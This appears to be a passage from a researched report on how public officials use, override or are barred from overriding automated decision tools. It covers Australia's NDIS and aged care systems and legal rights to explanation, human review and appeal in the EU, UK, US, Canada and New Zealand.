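An official can accept that a prediction is accurate and still disagree with the system's goal. A caseworker might accept an algorithm's prediction that Nils is less likely than Eva to find work without help, but give the training place to Eva because she would benefit more. The caseworker rejects the rule that the person in greatest need goes first.

Pokharel (2026) models this conflict between official priorities and an official's own view of who would benefit most in *Budgeting Discretion*. In the model, overriding has a downside for officials, so they save overrides for cases where they expect a large gain. When a place opens up in a service, that downside shrinks and officials will override for a smaller gain. The model therefore predicts that overrides depend on how many places are free as well as on who is applying. Pokharel compares the model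 with records from a homelessness service and finds systematic patterns in how staff use their discretion. Such records can't show whether staff who override more when places are free are pursuing a different goal or simply have more options.

A better test of why officials reject outputs would be to make the system more accurate by giving it the information it lacks. Rejections should then fall among officials who rejected outputs because that information was missing, but not among those who disagree with the system's goal.

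### What experiments and case records can show

In an experiment, researchers know which advice is wrong and randomly choose who sees it, so they can show that the advice changed people's answers. But they usually give everyone the same facts, so nobody has private information. Participants also don't have a queue of other cases or a family to face afterwards. Case records capture decisions made under those pressures, but the same entry can fit several motives, and often nobody knows what the right decision was.

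People may also not use a tool even if it helped them in an experiment. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* summarises an evaluation of a chatbot for benefits caseworkers in Los Angeles. The chatbot improved accuracy by an average of 40%, but during a 14-week pilot caseworkers tended to use it less over time.

Agencies could get some of the advantages of both methods by copying the inspections pilot. For a random sample of cases, a caseworker would record her decision before seeing the system's output and again afterwards. If her first decisions usually match the output, she agrees with the system. If she often changes her decision to match it, she is relying on the system, and an audit of those cases could show whether she is right to rely on it.

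### Training, more time or a different system

Training makes most sense when officials misjudge how reliable a system is, as in automation bias and unjustified distrust. The West Point results are encouraging because the cadets had learned about AI and were more willing to accept advice from a source described as well tested. But Kahn and colleagues can't show that training caused the difference. The cadets also needed less help, since they correctly identified 77% of aircraft in practice before receiving any advice, compared with 52% for the public.

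General experience doesn't seem to be enough, since years in the job were only weakly related to accuracy in the chatbot experiment. Trainers would probably have to show officials real outputs, some of them wrong, and tell them afterwards which were wrong. Training could also cover selective adherence, though the reversed result among Dutch civil servants is a reason to check that officials haven't started making the opposite mistake.

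Training won't help much when an official suspects an output is wrong but has no time to check it. She needs fewer cases, or a system that makes checking quicker. Gosciak and colleagues suggest that chatbots should quote the relevant policy word for word so that caseworkers can verify an answer, but they add that this depends on caseworkers having the time and motivation. If officials accept outputs because rejecting them takes longer, the agency should change the form officials use.

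When officials have useful information that the system lacks, the agency can add it to the system if it is easy to record, such as the start date of a new job. Otherwise, the agency can leave officials room to use it. A caseworker who keeps choosing Eva over Nils because she disagrees with the goal already understands the system. Her managers or the legislature have to decide whether the programme is for the people in greatest need or those it would help most, and then make the system and the instructions to staff match that decision.

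## Systems whose output officials may not change

More training and smaller caseloads help only officials who have the power to reject an output. Australia's federal government has taken that power away from the staff who assess older people for home care. It plans to do much the same in the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for about 750,000 people with permanent and significant disabilities.

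### From an interview to a budget

The National Disability Insurance Agency (NDIA) runs the scheme. Its staff use software to draft and cost a participant's plan, and they can amend the draft before approving it. In November 2025 managers told several hundred staff in Queensland how this would change. Lyons (2025), in *NDIS plans will be computer-generated, with human involvement dramatically cut*, reported what they said. The new process has six steps:

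1. An assessor employed by the agency interviews the participant.
2. The assessor adds a questionnaire about the participant's personal circumstances and surroundings, and extra assessments if the person has complex needs, such as home modifications.
3. The participant and any representatives check the information.
4. The assessor enters it into I-CAN version 6, a tool for assessing support needs.
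5. The software generates a budget.
6. A delegate, the official who signs off the plan, accepts the assessment or asks for a new one.

A director at the briefing stressed that the budget is "not a recommendation". A delegate who thinks it is too low cannot increase it and can only ask whether the assessor did the assessment correctly.

The agency told Lyons that the system isn't automated, because trained assessors carry out the assessments. The assessors do provide the inputs, but nobody at the agency chooses the sum. Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026) argue in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment* that involving a person makes a system less automated only if that person has real power over the outcome.

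The evidence for the rule comes from an internal briefing, and the agency could still change the rule before the new planning starts. abilityNEWS's *AI in the NDIS* called on the agency to say plainly whether a delegate can increase a budget and, if not, to justify the rule.

Officials who can't change the sum a system calculates have more reason to change the answers they enter into it. An assessor who thinks a participant deserves more money could describe them as needing more help, as US child welfare caseworkers did with foster payments. The agency then wouldn't learn that its model was giving some people too little.

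Australian disability services have used I-CAN for 20 years, but that doesn't show that budgets based on it will be right. A tool can describe someone's needs well while the model that turns its results into a budget allows too little money for them. Weisenberger (2026) writes in *I-CANnot. Is the computer algo replacing the clinician up to the task?* that nobody has properly validated or independently reviewed I-CAN for setting funding, and reports that a researcher's submission to the Senate questioned its scientific basis.

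### Why an appeal leads back to the same tool

The Administrative Review Tribunal can currently vary an NDIS plan itself. According to the legal advice managers described at the briefing, it won't be able to under the new system. A participant who disagrees with a budget would first ask for a reassessment and then for an internal review, which would involve another assessment with the same tool. If the tribunal then found that the assessment didn't reflect the person's circumstances, it could order a new one, but only the agency could carry it out.

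Brennan and colleagues cite a government fact sheet that gives part of the legal reasoning. According to the fact sheet, the assessment is an input to the decision to approve a plan, so a participant can't appeal against the assessment as a decision in its own right.

A model calculates the budget from the answers in the assessment. An appeal can establish that an answer is wrong, but it can't change the model.

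Suppose an assessor records that Tom needs help two nights a week when he needs it every night. A new assessment would correct *x*, and his budget should rise. Mina's assessor describes her accurately, but the model allows too little for someone who is deaf and has severe epilepsy. If she won at the tribunal, she would get only another interview, and an equally accurate assessment would produce the same *x* and the same budget.

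This would be a large change for the people who appeal. In the year to June 2025 they brought 7,132 new cases, 76% more than the year before, and Lyons reports that the agency's decision changed in 73% of cases. Appeals therefore often get results when the tribunal can change the plan. The 73% can't be applied to all NDIS decisions, because people with good grounds are more likely to appeal, and the new cases equalled only about 1% of participants. Some appellants would still succeed under the new rules, if their assessments were wrong in the way Tom's was.

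In People with Disability Australia's *Disability representative organisations call for transparency on ‘Computer-Generated NDIS Plans’*, twelve disability organisations asked the agency to publish its legal advice. They also objected that the agency had not clearly guaranteed that it would consider participants' written evidence.

### The 2026 Act and discretionary judgments

The agency had already planned the limits on delegates when the government brought a wider NDIS bill to Parliament in 2026. As introduced, the bill allowed the agency's chief executive to use computer programs even for actions that involve exercising discretion, making an evaluative judgment or forming a state of mind.

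Brennan and colleagues explain the difference between discretionary and non-discretionary decisions with two versions of an imaginary benefit. If the law gives it to everyone listed as a citizen in a database, software can check the list. If the law gives it to citizens at risk of poverty, someone has to judge how likely a person is to become poor. By 2024, Australian Acts contained 46 provisions that let a computer make decisions, but Brennan and colleagues knew of none that explicitly covered discretionary decisions.

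The bill listed the NDIS decisions that this power covered and let the minister add any others by legislative instrument. To add an evaluative decision, the minister only had to be satisfied that doing so was appropriate. A separate clause was apparently meant to limit software to the objective parts of such decisions, but it relied on operating procedures that the chief executive would write and Parliament couldn't disallow.

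The bill also allowed the chief executive to replace an automated decision that wasn't "correct or preferable", but the chief executive couldn't delegate this power to staff and didn't have to consider anyone's request to use it. Brennan and colleagues foresaw a bottleneck in the chief executive's office.

They also thought that participants might lose ordinary internal review, because the NDIS Act doesn't let chief executives review their own decisions. But under the bill, the substitution power didn't limit other rights of review. The effect was unclear, so they asked for clarification.

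The government's explanatory memorandum described human oversight of the final decision as an appropriate check when software automates part of an action. Brennan and colleagues replied that the bill did not require staff to exercise that oversight. In an article for UTS (2026), Santow and Sacher accepted that a computer could sensibly handle routine, low-value claims with clear criteria, but objected that the bill also covered decisions about what support a person needs.

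Parliament passed the bill in August 2026, and the Federal Register of Legislation lists the *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act* (2026) as Act No. 66 of 2026, in force. *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026), the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's summary of the July amendments, includes only one change on automation, which requires the chief executive to publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start. Parliament also required an independent review in 2029, which must examine the effect on rights of review and appeal.

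The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) lists the Senate's amendments, none of which concern automation. The power to automate discretionary judgments therefore appears to have survived, along with the chief executive's sole power to replace the results. Under one of the amendments, if the agency doesn't decide on a person's request for an unscheduled reassessment within 90 days, the request counts as refused, and the person can seek a review instead of waiting.

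The agency had intended to begin the new planning in mid-2026. The start date is now 1 April 2027, so there are no results yet to show how the budgets compare with people's needs.

### How the aged care tool classifies people

Australia's aged care system has used the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) since July 2024 to classify older people who want help at home. An assessor interviews the person and enters the answers, using whichever of 11 clinically validated questionnaires and tests apply. An algorithm then assigns the person to a basic home support programme or to one of eight levels of the Support at Home programme, or classifies them as ineligible for ongoing help.

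According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), a set of internal papers, the algorithm has three layers. The first assesses what the person can do, and the second assesses how well existing help meets their needs. The third adjusts for "compounding factors", which make a person's care more complicated than that of others with similar abilities and help.

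Aged care funding is A$10,731 a year for level 1 and A$78,106 for level 8, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*. A one-level error can raise or lower a person's funding by about A$5,300 to A$20,000 a year. A separate algorithm determines how urgently each person needs support.

In October 2025 a department official wrote in an internal email that the classification algorithm wasn't a black box and that independent experts could examine it. A year later the Commonwealth Ombudsman called the tool a "technological black box". The official explained that the third layer consists of regression equations. A statistician can read these, but the published rules didn't include them, so both descriptions make sense.

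### Removing the override in November 2025

On 31 October 2025 the department released a new manual for assessors, to take effect the next day with a new Aged Care Act. In it, the department told assessors not to use the override function to change a person's level of ongoing home support, for example from level 3 to level 4. They could still override the tool to recommend short-term help, such as end-of-life care, or a move to residential care. The software would prompt them for a reason, and the department would monitor overrides and notify the organisations that employ assessors of any that broke the guidance.

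The department's explanation was that the criteria for each level in the Aged Care Rules 2025 left no room for a different result. A human delegate still formally makes the classification decision, but must adopt the algorithm's result.

Officials expected staff to ask how they could know that the algorithm would be right. They prepared the answer that the department had built it on data from more than 22,000 assessments, which came from a three-month trial in 2023. The department had hired the consultants Taylor Fry to review the data, and their review, included in the internal papers, offers much less support than that answer implies.

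Taylor Fry mainly considered whether the data were good enough for a classification system that would run alongside funding decisions without determining them. The review didn't cover whether the system could replace a human decision-maker. Taylor Fry also noted that assessors had used each of the scales for incontinence and depression in under 3% of assessments, or fewer than about 660 cases. Most of the other people assessed probably didn't meet the criteria for those scales, but there is still less evidence about the people who did.

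According to the Hindustan Times article, the best way to build such a tool would be to assess many people, record the services they receive and find out whether those services produce good results. There is no public evidence that the department did this. Instead, experts used people's assessment answers to estimate how much support each person would need. The algorithm may therefore reproduce the experts' estimates consistently, but that would not show that the estimates were right.

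### Review requests and official inquiries

By March 2026 the department had received 834 requests for internal review of the tool's decisions. Staff completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25. At that pace they would do about 83,000 in five months, so roughly one assessment in 100 led to a request. This figure doesn't measure the error rate, since some people who complain have the right level, and others accept a wrong one because they don't know how the algorithm reached it or can't face an appeal. The Hindustan Times article also reports a 50% rise over three months in requests to the Older Persons Advocacy Network, which helps people with complaints.

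Some reported results are hard to defend. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* describes people who asked for reassessment because their health had worsened and were then assigned a lower level. Internal review may not help them much. A reviewer can correct a wrong answer in the assessment, but if the rules also bind the reviewer, the same answers will produce the same level, as they would for Mina.

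Assessors can see the result but aren't allowed to change it. The department has nonetheless blamed them for wrong results, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*.

The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, reported on 26 October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), he concluded that the department had administered the system unreasonably and hadn't explained publicly how answers lead to results. The trials and consultations the department cited in its defence had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier law. According to Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*, Anderson also said the department may still not understand key parts of the legal framework it created.

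The investigation is strong evidence that people had no good way to correct a bad result, but it didn't test whether the algorithm's clinical results were correct or how often they were wrong.

Anderson recommended a law allowing delegates to replace a result that is clinically inappropriate or against the older person's best interests. The department only noted the recommendation and pointed to a narrower plan, announced in July, for assessors to refer wrong results to the department. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair* reports that Anderson doubted this plan would be enough. The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027.

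The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October, though Anderson couldn't yet tell whether outside experts could use it to reproduce results. The government has ordered an independent review of both algorithms, due in the first half of 2027. In November a Senate committee called for an immediate change in the law to allow overrides at the time of assessment, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*.

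### Testing the case for a fixed result

The government's best argument is consistency, because two people with the same answers get the same funding whichever official handles their case. Studies of bail and employment services also give it some reason to distrust overrides, which often made decisions less accurate. But those researchers could compare the tools' predictions with what happened, and nobody has published a similar test of the NDIS budget model or the aged care tool. Aged care assessors had more freedom before November 2025, so the department could have checked whether their overrides from that period did more harm than good.

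A fixed formula also can't guarantee consistency if assessors answer the questions differently. Anderson found that the department hadn't checked whether all aged care assessors had the required clinical qualifications. For the NDIS, managers said that a background in allied health, such as physiotherapy or occupational therapy, was desirable but not mandatory. The organisation that accredits I-CAN assessors normally requires a relevant professional background.

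Critics also worry about unusual cases. A speaker quoted by abilityNEWS feared that generated plans would drift towards the average. A model can avoid this if it has inputs for whatever makes someone unusual. Where it doesn't, an official who knows the missing fact is the obvious safeguard. Swedish caseworkers' overrides worked best when the caseworkers knew a specific fact that the algorithm didn't take into account.

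The argument from speed is weaker. The government said automation would help the NDIS provide efficient, timely services, which is plausible for routine payment claims. But budgets and aged care levels still depend on a long interview. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System* reports that in October 2025 about 113,150 people were waiting an average of 53.5 days for an aged care assessment. Forbidding assessors to change the result afterwards does little to shorten that queue, and can lengthen it if people need a second interview to correct an error that an official could have fixed in minutes.

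Cost is clearly part of the motive. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) says that unforeseen growth threatens the NDIS's long-term sustainability. SBS News' *NDIS reforms set to become law* (2026) reports that the May budget forecast savings of A$37.8 billion over four years. That figure covers the whole package of cuts, so it doesn't show what the budget model alone would save. A formula makes spending easier to control, because changing one weight changes thousands of budgets. This is a legitimate reason to want a formula, but it has no bearing on whether a particular person's budget is right.

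In aged care, the department argues that funding is limited and that a standard method shares it out fairly. If the total is fixed, a generous override for one person leaves less for others. More than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help on 30 June 2026. However, Head Topics reports that an MP said the government had underspent by A$1.4 billion in the last financial year. The aged care minister, Sam Rae, blamed a shortage of capacity among providers. So at least in that year, the budget wasn't the only limit on how much care people received.

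The NDIA also says that participants will no longer have to spend time and money collecting medical reports. This could make the scheme fairer, since people with more money can buy more persuasive evidence. But managers told staff that they wouldn't have to consider independent medical evidence at all, so someone with a rare condition could lose the best way of showing what the interview had missed. The agency could stop requiring reports but still read any that participants send.

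### Proposals for rules across government

In 2023 the royal commission into Robodebt, an unlawful automated scheme for recovering welfare debts, recommended a framework to regulate automated decisions in Australian federal agencies. The federal government consulted on such a framework in late 2024, and in July 2026 it gave the Attorney-General the job of developing one. The 2026 announcement didn't itself create any rights or duties.

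iTnews reports that the information regulator checked the websites of 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions and found that only four disclosed that they automate decisions.

Some members of parliament have tried to move faster. By July the Senate had passed a bill, backed by opposition, Green and independent senators, that would require the aged care tool to support assessors' professional judgement rather than replace it. The House of Representatives, where the government has a majority, had not yet passed it.

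On 7 September Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced a bill covering all federal agencies. According to her summary, *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), agencies would have to disclose where they automate decisions, provide human oversight and a power to override in high-risk cases, and offer a right to a fast review. Chaney argues that the government's aged care remedy covers only results that are "clearly incorrect" and does nothing to prevent the same problem in the NDIS or other agencies.

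Chaney doesn't oppose automation itself, which she thinks can handle routine, rule-based decisions faster and more consistently than people can, leaving officials more time for complex cases (The Medical Republic, *No more Robodebt*). Her bill needs government votes to pass the House. In November, the Senate committee was still asking for a power to override the aged care tool, which suggests that neither bill had become law by then.

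## Legal rights to reasons, human review and appeal

People in several other countries already have some of the rights that Chaney's bill would give Australians. In those countries, a person's rights depend a good deal on whether software decided alone or an official took part.

| Law | When it applies | What the person gets | Can an official's involvement remove the right? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
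| EU data protection law, Article 22 | Software alone makes a decision with serious effects | Protection from such decisions, or safeguards where the law allows them | Yes, if the involvement is real |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | An agency bases a decision on a high-risk AI system's output | An explanation | No |
| UK data protection law, Articles 22A to 22D | A serious decision has no meaningful human involvement | Information, a say, human intervention and a way to contest | Yes, if the involvement is meaningful |
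| US Constitution | Government takes away a benefit or another protected interest | Notice and some kind of hearing | No |
| Canada's federal directive | Software makes or helps to make a decision | Notice, an explanation and information about appeals | No |
| New Zealand's social security law | Software decides without substantial human involvement | Notice that the agency used automation | Yes, but the ordinary right to a review remains |

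### Solely automated decisions in the EU

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Stopping someone's benefit has a legal effect, so Ruth could rely on Article 22 if no official took part in deciding her nil award.

Three exceptions allow an organisation to automate the decision fully if the person explicitly consents, if a contract with her makes it necessary, or if EU or national law authorises it. With consent or a contract, the GDPR itself gives her the right to get human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. A benefits agency will usually rely on legal authorisation, and that law must contain suitable safeguards. Ruth's rights would therefore depend partly on the safeguards her legislature wrote.

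A fraud flag is harder to bring under Article 22, because an agency can say that the flag only informs an official's later decision. The Court of Justice of the EU considered a similar argument in 2023. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score and that the bank had made the decision.

The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the organisation that receives the score "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would have been a gap in legal protection, because the bank made the formal decision but didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, while SCHUFA knew but would have had no duty under Article 22.

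The same reasoning could cover a government risk score that caseworkers nearly always follow. But the court didn't specify how high that rate must be, and the German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. VioGén's high acceptance rate wouldn't be enough to show that the reasoning applies in Spain, because a court would also need evidence of how officers reach their decisions.

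### What an agency has to explain

The GDPR also gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in these decisions. In 2025 the Court of Justice explained this right in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, another credit agency. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check.

The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step in the calculation would be enough. It might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

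An explanation of this kind could be very useful to Ruth. If the agency told her that it had counted earnings of 1,600, and that she would have received 400 with earnings of 800, she would see the mistake at once. But Huang and Grote's worry about selective "if only" statements still applies, because an agency could instead tell her only that she would have qualified if she had worked fewer hours.

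Dun & Bradstreet Austria had also cited trade secrets. The court ruled that a company that does so must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's. A national law can't rule out access in every case that involves a trade secret. This matters for public agencies too, since many buy their software from private companies.

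### The AI Act and its later dates

The EU's AI Act can give people a right to an explanation even if an official made the final decision. Article 86 applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision (SpringLex, *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, 2024).

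She gets no new decision under Article 86, and she has to use other law to challenge what she learns.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people should be able to understand a system's limits, watch for automation bias, and disregard or override its output. Under Article 26, the agency using the system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

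These two articles don't yet apply to the systems most relevant here. The Digital Omnibus, a regulation that postponed the Act's main high-risk rules, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before those rules were due to apply. According to the Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they now apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems listed in Annex III of the Act. The list includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, as well as many systems used in policing and migration.

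The start date of Article 86 is less clear. *Article 86* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the original date as 2 August 2026, and the article isn't in the part of the Act that The Legal 500 lists as postponed. But that part contains the rules that make a system high-risk. The right to an explanation might therefore have formally existed since August 2026, with no system legally classed as high-risk until December 2027. An agency would have a good argument for refusing requests for an explanation until then.

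High-risk systems already in use on the relevant date generally come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A special rule covers systems intended for public authorities, which had until 2 August 2030 to comply under the Act's original text.

Even then, the AI Act probably wouldn't cover Ruth's nil award, because the award came from a fixed formula and the Act's definition of AI isn't meant to include software that only carries out rules written by people. A machine-learning model that flagged her for fraud would be more likely to be covered, though it might be exempt. De Bellis, in *Automated Administrative Restrictive Decisions*, argues that Article 86 wouldn't apply to an AI system for detecting tax fraud, because the Act excludes systems that detect financial fraud from the high-risk list. But that exclusion appears in the entry on credit scoring, and the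 separate entry on public benefits doesn't have one, so an agency couldn't safely assume that its benefit fraud model is exempt.

### The four safeguards in the UK

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. The new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and don't apply to earlier decisions (Erskine-Fox, 2026, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*). Organisations may now generally make significant decisions by software alone if they have safeguards in place.

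Article 22C, inserted by the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025), requires measures that:

1. give the person information about the decision;
2. let her make representations about it;
3. let her obtain human intervention from the organisation;
4. let her contest it.

Stricter rules remain for sensitive information such as health, ethnicity or religion. An organisation can use it in a solely automated decision only with the person's explicit consent, or where a contract or the law provides a basis and there is also a substantial public interest. A claim for a disability benefit would normally involve health data, whereas Ruth's claim involves only her earnings, rent and household details.

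The human intervention comes from the organisation that made the decision, and Article 22C sets no deadline and no standard for deciding whether that decision was right. If Ruth's reviewer had to treat the payroll record as final, the agency could argue that it had heard her, involved a human and let her contest the decision, even though the result was still nil. Ministers can add to these safeguards by regulation, with Parliament's approval.

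The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, published draft guidance on the new articles in March 2026 and consulted on it until 29 May. The law firm Slaughter and May reports that under the draft, people must get information about the actual outcome and the aspects of their case that influenced it, and that repeating a general privacy notice is not enough.

The draft could also exclude some simple systems. In the ICO's view, software that only applies a rule set by a person, such as which payment cards to accept, isn't making a decision for these purposes, but software that evaluates information about someone, such as whether she is eligible to rent a property, is making one. A benefit formula resembles both examples, since people wrote the rule but the software applies it to a claimant's circumstances. It probably belongs with the rental example. The final wording matters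 because many government systems use fixed rules.

### When a click counts as human involvement

Suppose Ruth's agency produces 300 nil awards every morning and gives one official an hour to approve them, which allows 12 seconds for each. The official sees a name and an amount, clicks "confirm" and moves on. The agency then says that a person made all 300 decisions.

If a court accepted this, Ruth would lose the right to human intervention because an official had already been involved, even though nobody had looked at her payslips. She would have been better off if the agency had fully automated the decision, because the safeguards would then have applied.

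Even after the UK reform, organisations have an incentive to add an official to automated decisions, because doing so can let them avoid the four safeguards. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London councils by the law firm Shoosmiths, notes that the old ban encouraged organisations to design systems that fell outside Article 22. It expects the reform to remove this incentive where no sensitive data is involved. The reform does remove the need to escape a ban in those cases, but the incentive to avoid the safeguards remains.

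European data protection authorities anticipated the problem in their guidelines on Article 22, where they said that human involvement must be more than a token gesture and should come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. An official who can't change the output, like the delegates in Australia's aged care system, would fail this test however carefully she read the file. The official with 12 seconds may formally have the authority, but a regulator could still find that her involvement is a token gesture.

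Under the ICO's draft guidance, the official must be trained to understand the system's logic, limits and risks, and must be involved before the decision is applied to the person. Occasional spot checks aren't enough. Under Article 22A, anyone judging whether the involvement is meaningful must also consider how far the decision relied on profiling (using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone).

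An Austrian court has considered what real involvement looks like. In September 2025 it ruled on a tool that estimates jobseekers' prospects for the country's public employment service. According to Shoosmiths, these controls counted against treating the process as solely automated:

- training advisers to make their own assessment;
- routine human scrutiny of the results;
- keeping records;
- discussing the result with the jobseeker;
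- a right to independent review;
- moderation of the decisions.

This list requires more of advisers than clicking "confirm". Discussing the result with the jobseeker seems especially useful, since Ruth could then have mentioned her payslips. Still, most of the controls describe what advisers are supposed to do, and the California chatbot experiment showed that people may follow a wrong suggestion even when they are free to ignore it. A regulator checking whether officials exercise judgement would also want to know how long they spend on each case and how often they catch outputs that are known to be wrong.

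Ruth can't see any of this from her letter. The GDPR makes organisations responsible for showing that they comply, but she would have to suspect that the official had only clicked a button before she could raise it.

UK ministers can also decide by regulation, again with Parliament's approval, that a particular kind of process does or doesn't have meaningful human involvement. They could use this power to close the loophole or to widen it. Parliament has already chosen a much weaker test for the intelligence services, whose decisions aren't "entirely automated" if the process includes an opportunity for a person to accept, reject or influence them. The wording doesn't seem to require anyone to take that opportunity.

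The Court of Justice took a firmer line in a 2020 case about automated analysis of phone and internet data in France. It required individual re-examination by non-automated means before the authorities took any measure against a person. The case was about national security surveillance, so it doesn't directly settle what a benefits agency must do. But the same requirement would avoid the problem in Ruth's case, because someone would have to re-examine the result before it harmed her.

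When Article 22C doesn't apply, people in the UK can still object to a public body's use of their data for a public task, and the body must stop unless it shows compelling legitimate grounds. Shoosmiths points out that a person must consider at least the purpose and nature of the practice to answer the objection. That person needn't reconsider the individual decision, so an objection is a poor substitute for a review.

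### Due process in the United States

The US Constitution forbids government from depriving people of life, liberty or property without due process of law. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court applied this to welfare in New York. It held that people who qualify for welfare are legally entitled to it, so officials must offer a hearing before stopping payments. The recipient must get notice of the reasons, be able to give evidence and question witnesses, and receive a decision from someone impartial who explains it.

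This protection doesn't depend on whether software was involved. An agency can't avoid the hearing by having an official click "confirm".

Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the court allowed the government to stop a man's disability benefits before giving him a full hearing. Judges now weigh three factors from that case:

1. how important the interest at stake is to the person;
2. how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake, and how much another safeguard would help;
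3. what the safeguard would cost the government, in money and administration.

The court thought a hearing after his benefits stopped was enough for Eldridge, because disability benefits didn't depend on financial need, officials relied largely on medical documents, and he could get back pay if he won.

In an invented example, an agency stops 1,000 awards a month because of payroll records. Phoning every employer first would cost 10 per case, or 10,000 in all, and would prevent 20 wrongful stops. If each wrongful stop costs a claimant 400, the calls prevent losses of 8,000 and look too expensive. If a missed payment also leads to rent arrears and the real loss is 600, they prevent losses of 12,000 and look worthwhile. Judges don't normally do this calculation, but the value they put on a claimant's loss can affect whether a safeguard seems worth its cost. The calculation also depends on the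 error rate, which is why error rates matter in court. An agency that has never measured them can still say that its procedure is reliable, and the claimant may have no figures to challenge this.

*Goldberg* and *Mathews* both concerned people who were already receiving benefits. Someone whose first application fails is in a weaker position, because the government hasn't taken away anything she had.

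Federal agencies that use AI must also follow an April 2025 memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, which replaced the Biden administration's rules. It sets extra requirements for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems, assess and monitor their effects, train the staff who use them, and offer affected people timely human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate.

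AI can count as high-impact under the memorandum whether or not a person oversees the decision, so agencies can't avoid the requirements just by adding a nominal human check. But the memorandum dropped an earlier duty to notify people when AI contributed to a decision against them, which makes a right to appeal less useful to those who don't know AI was involved. Agency officials can also waive the requirements in some cases. Because the memorandum is an instruction to federal agencies, a claimant probably couldn't sue for a breach of it. It also doesn't directly bind the states, which run much of the welfare system.

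### Canada and New Zealand

Canada's federal government has had a Directive on Automated Decision-Making since 2019. It covers systems that assist officials as well as those that replace them. Before using a system, a department answers a questionnaire about the system's likely effects, and the answers place it at one of four impact levels. Software may decide alone at the lower two levels, but a person must make the final decision at the upper two. Departments must also give notice, explain decisions and tell people how to challenge them, with stricter requirements at higher levels.

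An agency therefore can't avoid the Canadian rules by having an official quickly approve the system's output, although that approval might satisfy the requirement for a human decision. The directive's enforcement is weak because it binds federal departments only as government policy and gives claimants no new statutory rights. Its reach is also limited because it doesn't cover the provinces, which run social assistance.

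New Zealand recently made full automation easier. Its Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill passed its third reading on 29 May 2026 under urgency, a procedure that speeds up lawmaking. It became law on 4 June (New Zealand Parliament, *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill*, 2026).

The responsible minister, Louise Upston, said in the New Zealand Government's *Improving welfare system efficiency* (2026) that the Ministry of Social Development would automate only straightforward decisions that require no discretion. The law gives the ministry broader power than this. 1News' *Govt lauds new law allowing AI to make benefit decisions* (2026) reports that the ministry can approve an automated system to "make any decision" or "exercise any power" under the provisions the law specifies, with appropriate safeguards. Much therefore depends on those safeguards, especially the ministry's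 own standard for automated decisions. The law sets out what this standard must consider and requires the ministry to consult the privacy and human rights commissioners on it.

The Privacy Commissioner supported the stronger safeguards but remained concerned about the general power, according to the Ministry of Social Development's *Departmental Disclosure Statement* (2026), an official summary of the bill. CCS Disability Action's *A machine should never decide if a disabled person survives* (2026) criticises Parliament for taking no public submissions. The country's Human Rights Commission also warned that Parliament had skipped a critical chance to test whether the safeguards protect people's rights.

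The ministry has already used the power to approve automated reviews from 1 July for two benefits for people raising children whose parents can't support them. The New Zealand Gazette's *Notice Under the Social Security Act 2018* (2026) allows software to exempt some people from a review, continue a benefit when someone confirms that nothing has changed, and suspend a benefit when someone doesn't respond in time.

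The suspensions need little judgement, but they can do the most harm. Someone who missed the letter because they were in hospital could lose their payments without any official asking why they hadn't replied. The ministry must give at least 20 working days' notice where practicable. According to Work and Income's *Modernising our processes* (2026), the ministry will tell people when it used automation, and a person will carry out any review they request. But that review happens after the payments have stopped, whereas in *Goldberg* the US Supreme Court required a hearing first.

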